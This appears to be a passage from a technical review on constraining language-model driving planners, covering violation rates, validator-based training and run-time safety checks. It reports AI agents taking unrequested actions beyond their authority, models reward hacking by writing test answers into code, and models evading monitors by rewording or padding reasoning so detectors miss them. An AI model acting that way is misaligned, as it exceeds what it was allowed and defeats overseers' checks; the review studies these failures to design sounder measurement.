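| Accuracy with leaks counted as failures | 74.3% | 62.0% |

The leaks made PlanGEN look better than it was, because the system carrying out the plan could copy the answer. On the calendar tasks, GRASP's original lead of two percentage points could easily have been chance, but it grew to 12 points once leaks counted as failures. GRASP had no advantage on a small set of hard mathematics problems, where each system leaked four answers and fell from 50% to 42%.

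The comparison may be unfair to PlanGEN. Srivastava and colleagues ran it from its published code and don't mention adding the ban to its prompts, so some of the difference may come from the ban rather than from GRASP's design.

Leaked puzzle answers are much easier to detect than low-level driving commands, because each puzzle has a known answer to search for. Each puzzle also needs only one plan, whereas driving requires a long series of related outputs. A leaked answer helps the system that receives it, while a brake command could cause an accident. Researchers could still score driving tasks the same way, counting a task as a success only if the planner also kept to its role.

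### Unauthorised steps in office tasks

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures violations in actions rather than text. The researchers tested 13 models on 648 simulated tasks in areas such as cloud computing, finance and scheduling. Each task has a permitted way to finish and several tempting steps that exceed the agent's authority and that nobody tells it to take. In one task, a user asks for a poll to find a meeting time. After closing the poll, the agent may notice a field that recommends calendar invitations and send them without being asked.

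A program labels a run as a violation if the agent makes any tool call on a prepared list, such as one that reads data the agent doesn't need or contacts people outside the task. A language model separately judges whether the agent completed the task. The models attempted each task up to four times. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Tasks with a violation in at least one run | Runs that completed the task | Runs that completed it without a violation |
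|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 72.9% | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 92.3% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43.4% | 56.5% | 91.9% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 23.6% | 35.0% | 82.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.8% | 25.1% | 62.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.9% | 6.7% | 26.9% | 25.1% |

The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per run or per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 57.1% per run and 66.2% per task, from the same runs. Cao and colleagues resampled whole tasks for some of their comparisons between models.

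Llama-4-Maverick had by far the lowest violation rate, mainly because it rarely completed a task. Ministral-3-14B finished tasks without a violation most often. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violation rate from 60.5% to 7.7%, but also cut its completion rate from 92.5% to 24.4%. Similarly, a driving planner that answered every scene with "keep this lane" would have a violation rate of zero.

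Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these rates don't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. To pass an automatic check, a task had to lead trial models to commit a violation in at least two of eight runs. Tasks that still failed this check after three rounds went to human reviewers. In a manual check of 20 tasks, only 14 had a sound, permitted way to complete the task, so some violations may have been hard to avoid. But for 86% of the tasks Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation.

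Office agents must also infer their authority from professional norms in many of the tasks, while MILD's driving planner has an explicit ban. The list of forbidden calls makes detection simple but misses violations nobody anticipated, so the true rates may be higher. A forbidden call also takes effect in the simulation, whereas a brake command in MILD's text does not reach the brake.

### What to report with a violation rate

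A reader needs the following information to interpret a violation rate or compare it with another:

- **Rule:** which commands count as violations, and whether advice to the driver can be one.
- **Counts:** the number of violations and the total, the unit, the time between plans, and how many outputs were invalid.
- **Planner:** the model version, prompt and sampling settings, and whether the rate describes its original outputs or those left after filtering.
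- **Scenes:** how many were ordinary and how many invited a violation, with a separate rate for each kind.
- **Detector:** its sensitivity and specificity, how many labelled outputs they rest on, and whether those outputs came from the same planner.
- **Result:** the flagged share and the corrected rate.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of independent drives and an interval that accounts for them, or an upper limit if there were no violations.
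- **Usefulness:** how often the planner gave an adequate answer without a violation.

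## How far can training reduce violations?

In Wang and colleagues' tests, training reduced the share of MILD's valid outputs that contained a low-level command from 8–12% to about 1% or less. A planner that updates every two seconds could still break the rule several times an hour. The training relied on an automatic validator to decide which outputs were better, so the planner may have partly learned to avoid wording that the validator detects.

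### Learning from revised drafts

MILD's planner is a small open model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B. To create examples for it, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 draft a plan for each driving situation. People checked the drafts against the PolicyAction schema, the applicable rules and the evidence, and had to revise 68.5% of them at least once.

In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the revised plans. Each training step slightly raises the probability of the tokens in a revised plan, given the situation and the text so far.

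Wang and colleagues made this cheaper with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model consists of large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the narrow dimension of *A* and *B*, and α sets the strength of the addition. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 32 and an α of 16. At that rank, adapting a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix means training 163,840 numbers instead of about 6.6 million.

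One weakness of using imitation to enforce a ban is that the model is trained only on good plans. Training on "leave more room" makes all other continuations less likely, but it doesn't mark "brake 0.3" as worse than a harmless rephrasing. The model also learns any errors that the reviewers missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's tendencies, such as giving cautious warnings, may have survived the revision.

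### How the validator scores a plan

The second stage is Evidence- and Constraint-weighted Policy Optimization (ECPO). It is a form of preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better of two outputs relative to the worse. In ECPO, a rule-based validator determines which output is better.

The validator checks a plan against four layers of constraints. The most important layer with a violation sets the severity level *L*, and *C* is the number of failed checks across all layers. The last column gives the core score, explained below, for a plan with a single violation.

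| Layer | Example of a check | *L* | Core score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal regulations | Does the plan comply with a stop sign? | 4 | 0 |
| Vehicle limits | Does the car have the function the plan uses? | 3 | 0.15 |
| Driver preferences | Does the plan avoid known causes of discomfort? | 2 | 0.40 |
| Contextual evidence | Is the plan cautious enough for the hazards? | 1 | 0.65 |
| No violation | | 0 | 1 |

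In one test case, GPT-5 set the cabin to 26 degrees for a driver whose profile listed a range of 22 to 24. That violates a driver preference, so the severity level would be at least 2.

The core score combines the two numbers:

$$s_{\text{core}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{L}{4}-0.1\min(C,10)\right)$$

With one contextual violation, *L* and *C* are both 1, and the core score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65.

The validator also computes an evidence score and a structure score, each between 0 and 1. For the evidence score, it calculates how many of the items cited for each action match the description of the scene or the retrieved rules, and averages this share over the actions. The structure score starts at 1 and loses fixed amounts for defects such as a missing field or an action without a rationale. The total is

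$$\text{ECPO}=0.5\,s_{\text{core}}+0.3\,s_{\text{evidence}}+0.2\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

A plan with one contextual violation, three quarters of its evidence confirmed and a perfect structure would score 0.325 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.75.

Wang and colleagues describe the law as a hard boundary that nothing can override, but the total score doesn't guarantee this. A plan that breaks a traffic law has a core score of 0, but its total is still 0.5 if its evidence and structure scores are perfect. A plan with one contextual violation, no confirmed evidence and a structure score of 0.8 gets 0.325 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.485. Training that compared these two plans would favour the illegal one.

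Such a reversal can occur even when most of a plan's evidence is confirmed. A plan that exceeds one vehicle limit, has a perfect structure and gets 70% of its evidence confirmed also scores 0.485. The order can even fail within the core score, where seven contextual violations give a lower score (0.05) than a single vehicle-limit violation (0.15). Wang and colleagues say that the layers are graded penalties rather than pass-or-fail tests. Still, comparing severity levels first and using the total only to break ties would easily preserve the order.

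### From scores to training

For each situation *u*, the model writes a number of candidate plans, and the validator scores them. The highest-scoring plan becomes *y*⁺ and the lowest-scoring *y*⁻. Wang and colleagues generated only two candidates per situation, so these are simply the better and the worse of the two. The training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[w(u)\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(f_\theta(u,y^+)-f_\theta(u,y^-)\big)\Big)\right]$$

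Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the language model's score for a plan, on a logarithmic scale, with higher scores for more probable plans. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly differences in score count. If the model already gives the better plan a much higher probability, σ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the pair has little effect. If the model gives the worse plan a higher probability, the loss is large, and training shifts probability towards the better plan.

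The weight *w*(*u*) grows with the difference between the two validator scores. If the weight were proportional to the difference, a pair with scores of 0.94 and 0.43 would count 17 times as much as a pair with scores of 0.94 and 0.91. The weighting also limits the damage from narrow reversals like the one between 0.5 and 0.485.

ECPO resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The standard DPO loss is

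$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid u)}\right)\right]$$

π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a plan, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to it. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before DPO training. DPO measures how much training has changed the probability of each plan, which discourages the model from moving far from the reference.

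ECPO has no reference model. To keep the planner from drifting, it continues the supervised fine-tuning at the same time and adds the two losses together, with a factor λ for the strength of the preference part:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECPO}}$$

The other two differences are that standard DPO gives all pairs the same weight and usually gets its preferences from people. A validator can compare far more pairs than people could, but if it makes a mistake, it repeats that mistake in every pair.

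Preference training also gets less useful data as violations become rare. The model can learn the difference directly from pairs in which exactly one candidate contains a low-level command. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of containing one, 18% of pairs are of this kind, but at a 1% chance, only about 2% are. Developers can partly compensate by choosing situations that make violations more likely.

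### MILD's results

Wang and colleagues built their tests from three sets of recordings. DMD shows drivers inside the car, and DriveLM shows the road outside. AIDE has both views of the same moment, in ordinary driving and in safety-critical events. To get more cases with both views, the researchers paired DMD drivers with unrelated DriveLM scenes and called the result Mixed. An anxious driver in Mixed may be reacting to something that isn't in the road scene, so AIDE is the more realistic test.

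The baselines are GPT-5 and the untrained versions of the two small models, all given the same schema and instructions. The low-level command rate is the share of schema-valid plans that contain at least one low-level command. This rate is separate from schema validity and the severity level. Under MILD's rule, a low-level command invalidates the output, but for this measurement a plan containing one can still count as schema-valid.

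| Planner | Mixed: valid plans | Mixed: low-level commands | AIDE: valid plans | AIDE: low-level commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.35% | 10.76% | 55.25% | 2.24% |
| Llama, untrained | 96.31% | 13.15% | 94.83% | 12.18% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 96.46% | 10.06% | 99.83% | 8.21% |
| Llama, with ECPO | 97.20% | 0.92% | 100% | 1.03% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.29% | Not reported | 0.10% | Not reported |
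| Qwen, fine-tuned | 96.46% | 11.77% | 99.83% | 8.04% |
| Qwen, with ECPO | 98.24% | 0.98% | 100% | 0.35% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen to follow the format almost perfectly but was much less effective at reducing low-level commands. Llama's rate of these commands fell by only about a quarter on Mixed and a third on AIDE. Adding ECPO then cut the rates by a factor of 8 to 23.

Surprisingly, 8% to 12% of valid plans still contained a command after the models were trained on plans that people had cleaned up. The reviewers may have missed some commands, or the small models may have retained behavior from before this training. The check may also flag harmless sentences about braking, in which case some of the later improvement would come from the models avoiding those sentences.

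The violation rates cover only valid plans, but this doesn't explain the improvement. Even if every invalid plan contained a command after ECPO and none did before, the rate among all plans on Mixed would still have fallen from 9.7% to 3.7% for Llama and from 11.4% to 2.7% for Qwen. GPT-5's low rate on AIDE is harder to interpret because nearly half of its plans were invalid.

The final rates are imprecise. Wang and colleagues trained each planner five times, and Qwen's rate of 0.98% on Mixed has a standard deviation of 0.89 percentage points. The reduction is much larger than this variation. If the rates on AIDE after ECPO carried over to the road, Qwen would commit about 6 violations an hour and Llama about 19, at 1,800 plans an hour.

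The violation rate may depend on the scene. Qwen's plans contained a low-level control command 0.12% of the time when both driver and traffic were unremarkable, and 0.45% of the time when only the traffic or the car's own motion was critical. This difference is uncertain but plausible.

Better perception would probably not reduce violations much. When Wang and colleagues gave the trained planners the correct description of each scene instead of one from the perception model, the rate of low-level commands changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all four comparisons, though the planners became slightly better at addressing hazards.

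In the evaluation, the planners wrote plans only for recorded scenes, and nobody drove with the system. So the results can't show how a driver would react to the advice, or whether one plan would lead to a situation where the next plan contains a command.

### Which part of the score mattered

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the Qwen planner with DPO, and others with ECPO using a score that lacked one of its three parts. The hazard score in the table rates how well a plan addresses the main dangers in the scene on a scale from 0 to 100.

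| Training | Mixed: low-level commands | Mixed: hazard score | AIDE: low-level commands | AIDE: hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.77% | 55.7 | 8.04% | 63.0 |
| DPO | 10.50% | 57.2 | 7.50% | 64.5 |
| ECPO without core score | 8.50% | 63.8 | 6.20% | 72.1 |
| ECPO without evidence score | 1.55% | 52.1 | 0.55% | 73.1 |
| ECPO without structure score | 2.10% | 62.5 | 1.15% | 71.8 |
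| Full ECPO | 0.98% | 64.6 | 0.35% | 73.5 |

Most of the reduction disappears without the core score. The core score therefore probably penalizes low-level commands, perhaps through the check for functions the car doesn't have, although the validator's list of example checks doesn't mention such commands. If only the structure score penalized them, removing it should have brought most of them back, but it had a much smaller effect.

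DPO's poor result is weak evidence that ECPO's loss function is better, because Wang and colleagues don't state where the DPO pairs came from, and the pairs may have contained little information about low-level commands. ECPO without the core score kept the new loss and its weighting but, like DPO, left most of the commands in place. The choice of what to penalise therefore seems to matter more than the exact formula.

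A planner could avoid low-level commands by saying less about danger. Full ECPO didn't cause this, since the hazard score rose on both datasets. On Mixed, however, the version without the evidence score produced few commands and had a lower hazard score than fine-tuning alone. Rewarding evidence may have kept the planner from becoming vague, although the version without that reward did well on AIDE.

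### What the human ratings cover

Two experts, who didn't know which model had written each plan, answered three yes-or-no questions about a sample of the valid plans: whether the plan broke any constraint, whether it was safe, and whether the evidence supported it. The researchers combined the answers into one score, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and counted disagreements as a no. On AIDE, ECPO raised the average score from 68 to 88 for Llama and from 68 to 89 for Qwen.

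These ratings are valuable because they don't depend on the validator, and they correlate strongly with its scores (0.87, where 1 means identical rankings). But none of the questions is specifically about low-level commands. On Mixed, Llama's expert score rose only from 79 to 80 while its rate of low-level commands fell to less than a tenth, so the expert score can't replace a human count of role violations.

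Wang and colleagues also asked twenty drivers in China to rate plans for adequacy, comfort and explanation on a five-point scale. The plans came from the full system and two reduced versions, one without information about the driver and one without information about the road. In scenes where the driver's state was the main problem, average adequacy fell from 4.5 to 2.9 without the information about the driver. This supports giving the planner both kinds of information. But all three versions used the same ECPO-trained planner, so the ratings provide no evidence about the training.

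### Traffic rules in an earlier system

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured a different kind of violation, in which the model proposes a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule, such as accelerating at a red light. The model is supposed to output control values, since it predicts the car's speed and course as well as describing the next manoeuvre. The table shows how the violation rate changed on two driving datasets as the researchers added modules.

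| System | When the new module works | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 11.64% | 1.03% |
| Plus a new loss for numbers | During training | 8.44% | 1.46% |
| Plus similar past drives | During training and use | 5.90% | 1.03% |
| Plus a check against traffic rules | During use | 4.50% | 0.75% |

The new loss penalises a predicted speed of 92.5 more than one of 12.4 when the correct value is 12.5, which ordinary training on text doesn't do. The second module finds recorded drives that resemble the current one and adds them to the model's input. The last module checks the proposed manoeuvre against weighted traffic rules and, if they conflict, has the model answer again.

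On BDD-X, the violation rate fell by 61% in total, but training alone accounts for less than half of the reduction. The final drop, from 5.90% to 4.50%, comes from a check that runs while the model is in use. On DriveLM, the new loss didn't help. The test set has only 685 conversations, so the differences amount to a few cases.

The final check left some violations because its rules are not absolute. Each rule is weighted against the assumption that the model's proposal is right, so a strong proposal can outweigh a rule. A ban on low-level commands would be simpler to enforce in this respect, because there is never a legitimate reason to override it.

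SafeAuto's percentages aren't directly comparable with MILD's because a planner can break a traffic rule without issuing a low-level command, as with "accelerate" at a red light. "Brake 0.3" at the same light may be legal but would violate MILD's role.

### Avoiding the word and keeping the command

A validator can score a plan only on what it detects. Suppose two candidate plans both slow the car with a command the planner's role forbids, one worded "brake gently" and the other "ease off the pedal". If the validator searches for "brake", it scores the second plan higher, and training makes "ease off the pedal" more likely. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the model occasionally produces both phrases.

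Training can produce both such evasion and real improvement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans contain a low-level command before training, and the validator detects 80 of them. After training, it detects only 5. If 60 of the 75 plans no longer detected became harmless and the other 15 still contain commands, but in wording that the validator misses, then 35 plans contain undetected commands, including the original 20. The detected rate falls by 94%, from 8% to 0.5%, but the true rate falls by only 60%, from 10% to 4%.

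Nobody has shown that this happened in MILD, but the published results don't rule it out, because Wang and colleagues used the same automatic validator to train the planner and to measure its compliance. They didn't report a separate human count of low-level commands.

After training, a change of wording can be evasion or real compliance. If the planner tells a driver to "leave more room" instead of "brake", the driver decides how to do it, which is what MILD is for. "Ease off the pedal" is evasion because it still tells the driver which control to use. Someone has to read the new phrases to tell which one the training produced.

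Google saw a related effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

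During the run, the model's use of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the actual number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any released model, and the shortcuts were in the solutions rather than in the text that the penalty covered. In MILD, by contrast, the forbidden command is itself text, so a planner that stops writing commands in any form has stopped breaking the rule. The remaining risk is that the planner still gives commands but words them differently.

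### Checks that training cannot influence

The most direct remedy is a second detector that is not used in training. It should work differently from the first, because two keyword lists would probably miss the same phrases. If the measured violation rate falls from 10% to 1% with the first detector but only from 10% to 6% with the second, the planner has probably learned to avoid the first detector. Developers still need to correct both figures for detector errors.

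*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows how misleading the detector used in training can be. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to solve programming problems. The model could see one test for each program, and it could cheat by writing that test's answer directly into the code. In six runs, the training penalised the model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which is a sign of cheating.

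All six runs ended with a median detector score of zero, but the share of programs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. The detector's score alone therefore could not distinguish the two groups. In the runs with heavy cheating, the model had often learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which delayed the sign until after the point where the detector checked for it.

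Human review is slower but can catch wording that neither detector covers. In the example above, people who read all 995 plans that the validator passed would find the 35 remaining commands. A random sample is usually enough to estimate how many remain. Reviewers should not know which planner wrote a plan or what the validator decided.

Developers can also use the reviewers' findings to improve training. They can add the phrases that the validator missed to it, and create pairs in which the better plan warns just as urgently but contains no low-level command. For example, they could pair "ease off the pedal" with "the gap is closing quickly, leave more room". Matching the urgency makes the planner less likely to learn to omit warnings.

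A held-out detector gradually becomes less reliable as a test if developers use it to choose between versions of a planner. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the lowest violation rate on that detector, they may have picked a version whose violations happen to be worded in ways that this detector misses too. The final measurement therefore needs another detector or fresh human labels.

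The Gemini run is also a reason to penalise only the planner's finished output. Dragan and Popa give it as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

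## Is a plan that passes the check safe to carry out?

After training, up to about 1% of MILD's valid plans still contained a low-level command. A run-time check can reject these plans, but the car or its driver may then need a replacement within seconds. Plans that pass can also be dangerous, because the check only confirms that the planner made a permitted kind of decision. For example, "change lane right" passes even when another car is in the way.

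### What to do with a rejected plan

Suppose the planner writes "The road is wet. Brake 0.3 and steer 2 degrees left", and the validator rejects the plan. The table shows the main ways to continue. The clamping example uses a different plan because a sentence has no nearest permitted value.

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The planner receives an error message and writes a new plan | This takes time, and the new plan may fail too |
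| Repair the text | Software deletes the second sentence | "The road is wet" doesn't tell the driver what to do |
| Keep the last valid plan | The display still shows "keep 50 m" | The advice may be out of date |
| Clamp | Software raises a suggested gap of 20 m to 40 m | The rest of the plan may not suit the new value |
| Abort | The display shows nothing | The driver may miss an urgent warning |
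| Use a fixed fallback | The display shows a message that people approved in advance | The message can't reflect unusual circumstances |

In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) kept the last valid plan when a new one was invalid. They were testing whether language models drive like people, so their models wrote accelerations directly, which a restricted planner may not do. Two simulated cars, each controlled by its own copy of the model, approached a point where their lanes merged. Once a second, each copy wrote a list of accelerations for the next four seconds, and its car carried out the first second.

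If an answer had the wrong length or contained a value outside the permitted range, the software used the most recent valid list. That list has three seconds left, enough to cover three failed answers in a row, but it doesn't reflect what the other car has done since. The researchers don't report how often answers failed, so it is unclear how well this fallback works.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) combines clamping and aborting in a simulated drone. The planner writes a whole mission as a list of steps, such as taking off to 5 m and then flying 3 m forward, and separate software checks every movement before it reaches the autopilot. If an altitude is outside the permitted band, the software changes it to the nearest limit. If a movement would take the drone outside a fixed area around its take-off point, the software aborts the step and reports the failure to the planner,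 which can try again a limited number of times. The different treatment makes sense because a slightly lower flight often still serves its purpose, whereas moving a destination to the edge of the area may leave the drone far from where it needs to be.

Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions but describe the results as preliminary and give no success rates. Some aborts ended the whole mission. A drone can often hover until it gets a new plan, but a car in moving traffic can't wait in place.

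### Twenty seconds without a plan

A rejection can be dangerous if the car has no default. Suppose the car on the wet road is driving itself at 90 km/h, 60 m behind a car doing 80 km/h. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, found that GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to propose manoeuvres and a program took 0.033 seconds to check them. The table uses these times and assumes that the check rejects three plans in a row. Without a default, the car holds its speed until a plan passes. With one, it immediately starts to slow down and reaches the speed of the car ahead after six seconds.

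| Time | Event | Gap without a default | Gap with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The planner starts work | 60 m | 60 m |
| 5.6 s | The check rejects the first plan | 44 m | 52 m |
| 11.2 s | The check rejects the second plan | 29 m | 52 m |
| 16.8 s | The check rejects the third plan | 13 m | 52 m |
| 21.6 s | | Collision | 52 m |

The car without a default has even less time if the car ahead brakes. If the car ahead starts to brake at 5 metres per second squared after six seconds, the two collide 3.6 seconds later, before the planner has finished its second plan.

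A faster model would help. The small Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues also tested took 0.67 seconds per attempt, so three would take about two seconds, with the gap still at 54 m. But a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason, so the car still needs a default.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) used both a quick default and a slower planner on a wheeled robot in an office. When a person came too close, software that didn't involve the language model sent a revised navigation command, typically within 0.22 seconds. A new plan from the language model typically took 18 seconds. In one of five simulated factory missions, the robot hit a pedestrian when the crowd left it no acceptable new plan within the time allowed. Asking the planner again can therefore fail even when it works properly, because there may be no acceptable plan left.

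In Wang and colleagues' system the planner isn't driving, so a rejection by MILD's validator costs the driver only a piece of advice.

### Checking the manoeuvre as well as the words

A plan in a valid format can still be unsafe. Mohammad and colleagues checked only the length of the list and the range of its values. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 25% of the 110 simulated merges ended in a collision, compared with none for OpenAI's o3 and 3% for human drivers in the same task.

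Lin and colleagues' system, SanDRA, checks whether the car can carry out a manoeuvre without a collision. The planner chooses from four speed actions (keep, accelerate, decelerate and stop) and three lane actions (follow the lane, move left and move right). The procedure is:

1. Software describes the traffic in words and lists the actions that the road allows.
2. The language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" and "follow the lane", from best to worst.
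3. A program translates the first pair into a logical formula and can add traffic rules to it.
4. The program computes every position and speed the car could reach at each moment while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. This is called the reachable set.
5. If the reachable set is empty at any moment, the program rejects the pair and checks the next one.
6. The car carries out the first pair that passes, or passes its reachable sets to a trajectory planner as limits.

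If no pair passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory that another program has computed in the meantime. It does the same if the language model answers too late, gives an invalid answer or loses its connection.

For "accelerate" and "follow the lane", the formula is

$$\varphi=\mathbf{G}(a>0.2)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}(\text{car is in its current lane})$$

where **G** means "at every moment", *a* is the acceleration in metres per second squared and ∧ means "and". The pair passes if the reachable set for φ never becomes empty within the next few seconds.

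The program computes a set that is slightly too large, because the exact one is generally too hard to compute. An empty set therefore proves that the manoeuvre is impossible, but the manoeuvre may also be impossible when the set isn't empty. The trajectory planner still has to find a path the car can follow and may fail, which is another reason to have the fail-safe trajectory ready.

The traffic rules include a safe following distance:

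$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}+v\,t$$

Here *v* and *b* are the car's speed and maximum deceleration, *v*<sub>lead</sub> and *b*<sub>lead</sub> are those of the car ahead, and *t* is the reaction time. The first two terms are the difference between the two cars' braking distances, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts. If the car on the wet road can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the one ahead at 8, and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, the safe distance is about 31 m. The car without a default has less than that by the second rejection.

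In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a traffic light at 28 km/h and the passenger has asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o ranks three options:

1. **Accelerate and move right.** The reachable set is empty after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead would be in the way, so the program rejects this option.
2. **Keep the speed and move right.** The program rejects this too, because of a collision.
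3. **Decelerate and follow the lane.** This avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do, within the assumed limits on their behaviour, but it fails once the program adds the traffic rules. The car is already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason.

The car therefore follows the fail-safe trajectory and stops. All three options used only permitted words, so the first would have passed a search for low-level commands.

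On 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. The first proposal alone was safe in 74% to 92% of cases across the study's experiments, depending on the manoeuvre. For these figures, a proposal counted as safe if it avoided the recorded movements of the other vehicles, whether or not it followed the traffic rules.

Lin and colleagues also tested the system in simulated highway traffic at three levels of difficulty, comparing it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver. They compared two ways of predicting how other vehicles would move. One assumes the most likely movement, and the other allows for every movement possible within set limits.

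| System | Runs without a collision | Time in fail-safe mode | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | Not applicable | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely movement | 73–83% | 7% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely movement and traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% | 68–84 m |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 4–8% | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, all possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

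Allowing for all possible movements prevented every collision, with little loss of distance. When the check allowed for only the most likely movement, the car could end up with no safe action left, and the fallback failed too. Adding the traffic rules put the car in fail-safe mode about a quarter of the time, partly because most scenes began with the cars too close together.

Each run lasted only six seconds, and each level of difficulty had ten starting scenes, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence by itself. The mathematical argument behind the check is stronger, but it assumes that other drivers stay within the predicted limits, which a car that suddenly drove the wrong way might not do.

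Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model took longer than checking three, but less time than GPT-4o or the small Qwen3 model needed to answer. A conventional program could therefore find the safe manoeuvres sooner. The language model is useful for choosing among them, for example to suit the passenger.

### Permitted, but far too slow

A planner can also drive badly while avoiding forbidden commands and most collisions. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), Anvar, Chen and colleagues limited two small language models to five actions in a highway simulator: move left, move right, go faster, slow down or do nothing. The simulator's controllers handled the steering and acceleration. The prompt put safety first but also set a target speed of about 108 km/h when that was safe.

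The table compares the models with a conventional program that learned the task by trial and error. Each figure comes from 100 simulated drives, and speeds are converted to km/h from the study's scores.

| Driver | Highway: no collision | Highway: average speed | Merging: no collision | Merging: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error program | 89% | 96 km/h | 73% | 99 km/h |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 80 km/h | 31% | 92 km/h |
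| Gemma3-12B | 91% | 75 km/h | 75% | 77 km/h |

Gemma had the best safety record in both tests but drove only slightly faster than 72 km/h, the bottom of the study's speed scale, and never changed lanes. In one situation, the car was one second from a collision in its own lane and had four seconds of room in the lane to the right. The prompt recommended changing lanes in such cases, but both models chose to slow down.

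This caution worked well in the simulator because faster vehicles overtook the slow car and drove away, leaving less and less traffic around it. On a real highway, vehicles approaching from behind could make such slow driving dangerous. Qwen's poor record at merging also shows that having few options doesn't make a planner safe.

Anvar and colleagues leave open whether larger models would do better, but their results are a reason to measure speed and progress as well as violations and collisions.

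### Four words that work the throttle

Restricting a planner to a few keywords doesn't necessarily limit its control over the car. In Nukapotula and colleagues' driving test, a language model that can read camera images chose one of four keywords about once a second: ACCELERATE, COAST, BRAKE or EMERGENCY_STOP. The keyword changed a stored target speed, and a controller continuously adjusted the throttle and brake to reach it. ACCELERATE raised the target by a fixed amount, and BRAKE halved it.

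At 90 km/h, one BRAKE lowers the target speed to 45 km/h, and two more lower it to about 11 km/h. Over ten seconds, the planner can choose among more than a million sequences of keywords, many of which produce different speeds. Nukapotula and colleagues therefore describe the model's control over the car as continuous. A schema that permits only these four keywords would be easy to enforce, but the planner would still largely control the car's speed.

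Designers can limit this power by restricting what each keyword does. For example, the software could lower the target speed by at most 5 km/h per keyword and leave harder braking to a separate emergency system. The planner's vocabulary would stay the same, but a mistaken BRAKE would have a much smaller effect.

The researchers took another approach, which they call a shield. It predicts the next few moments for each of the four keywords and checks each prediction against rules learned from recorded drives, such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance. If the model's choice would break a rule while a vehicle or pedestrian is close, the shield replaces it with the keyword with the best predicted safety margin.

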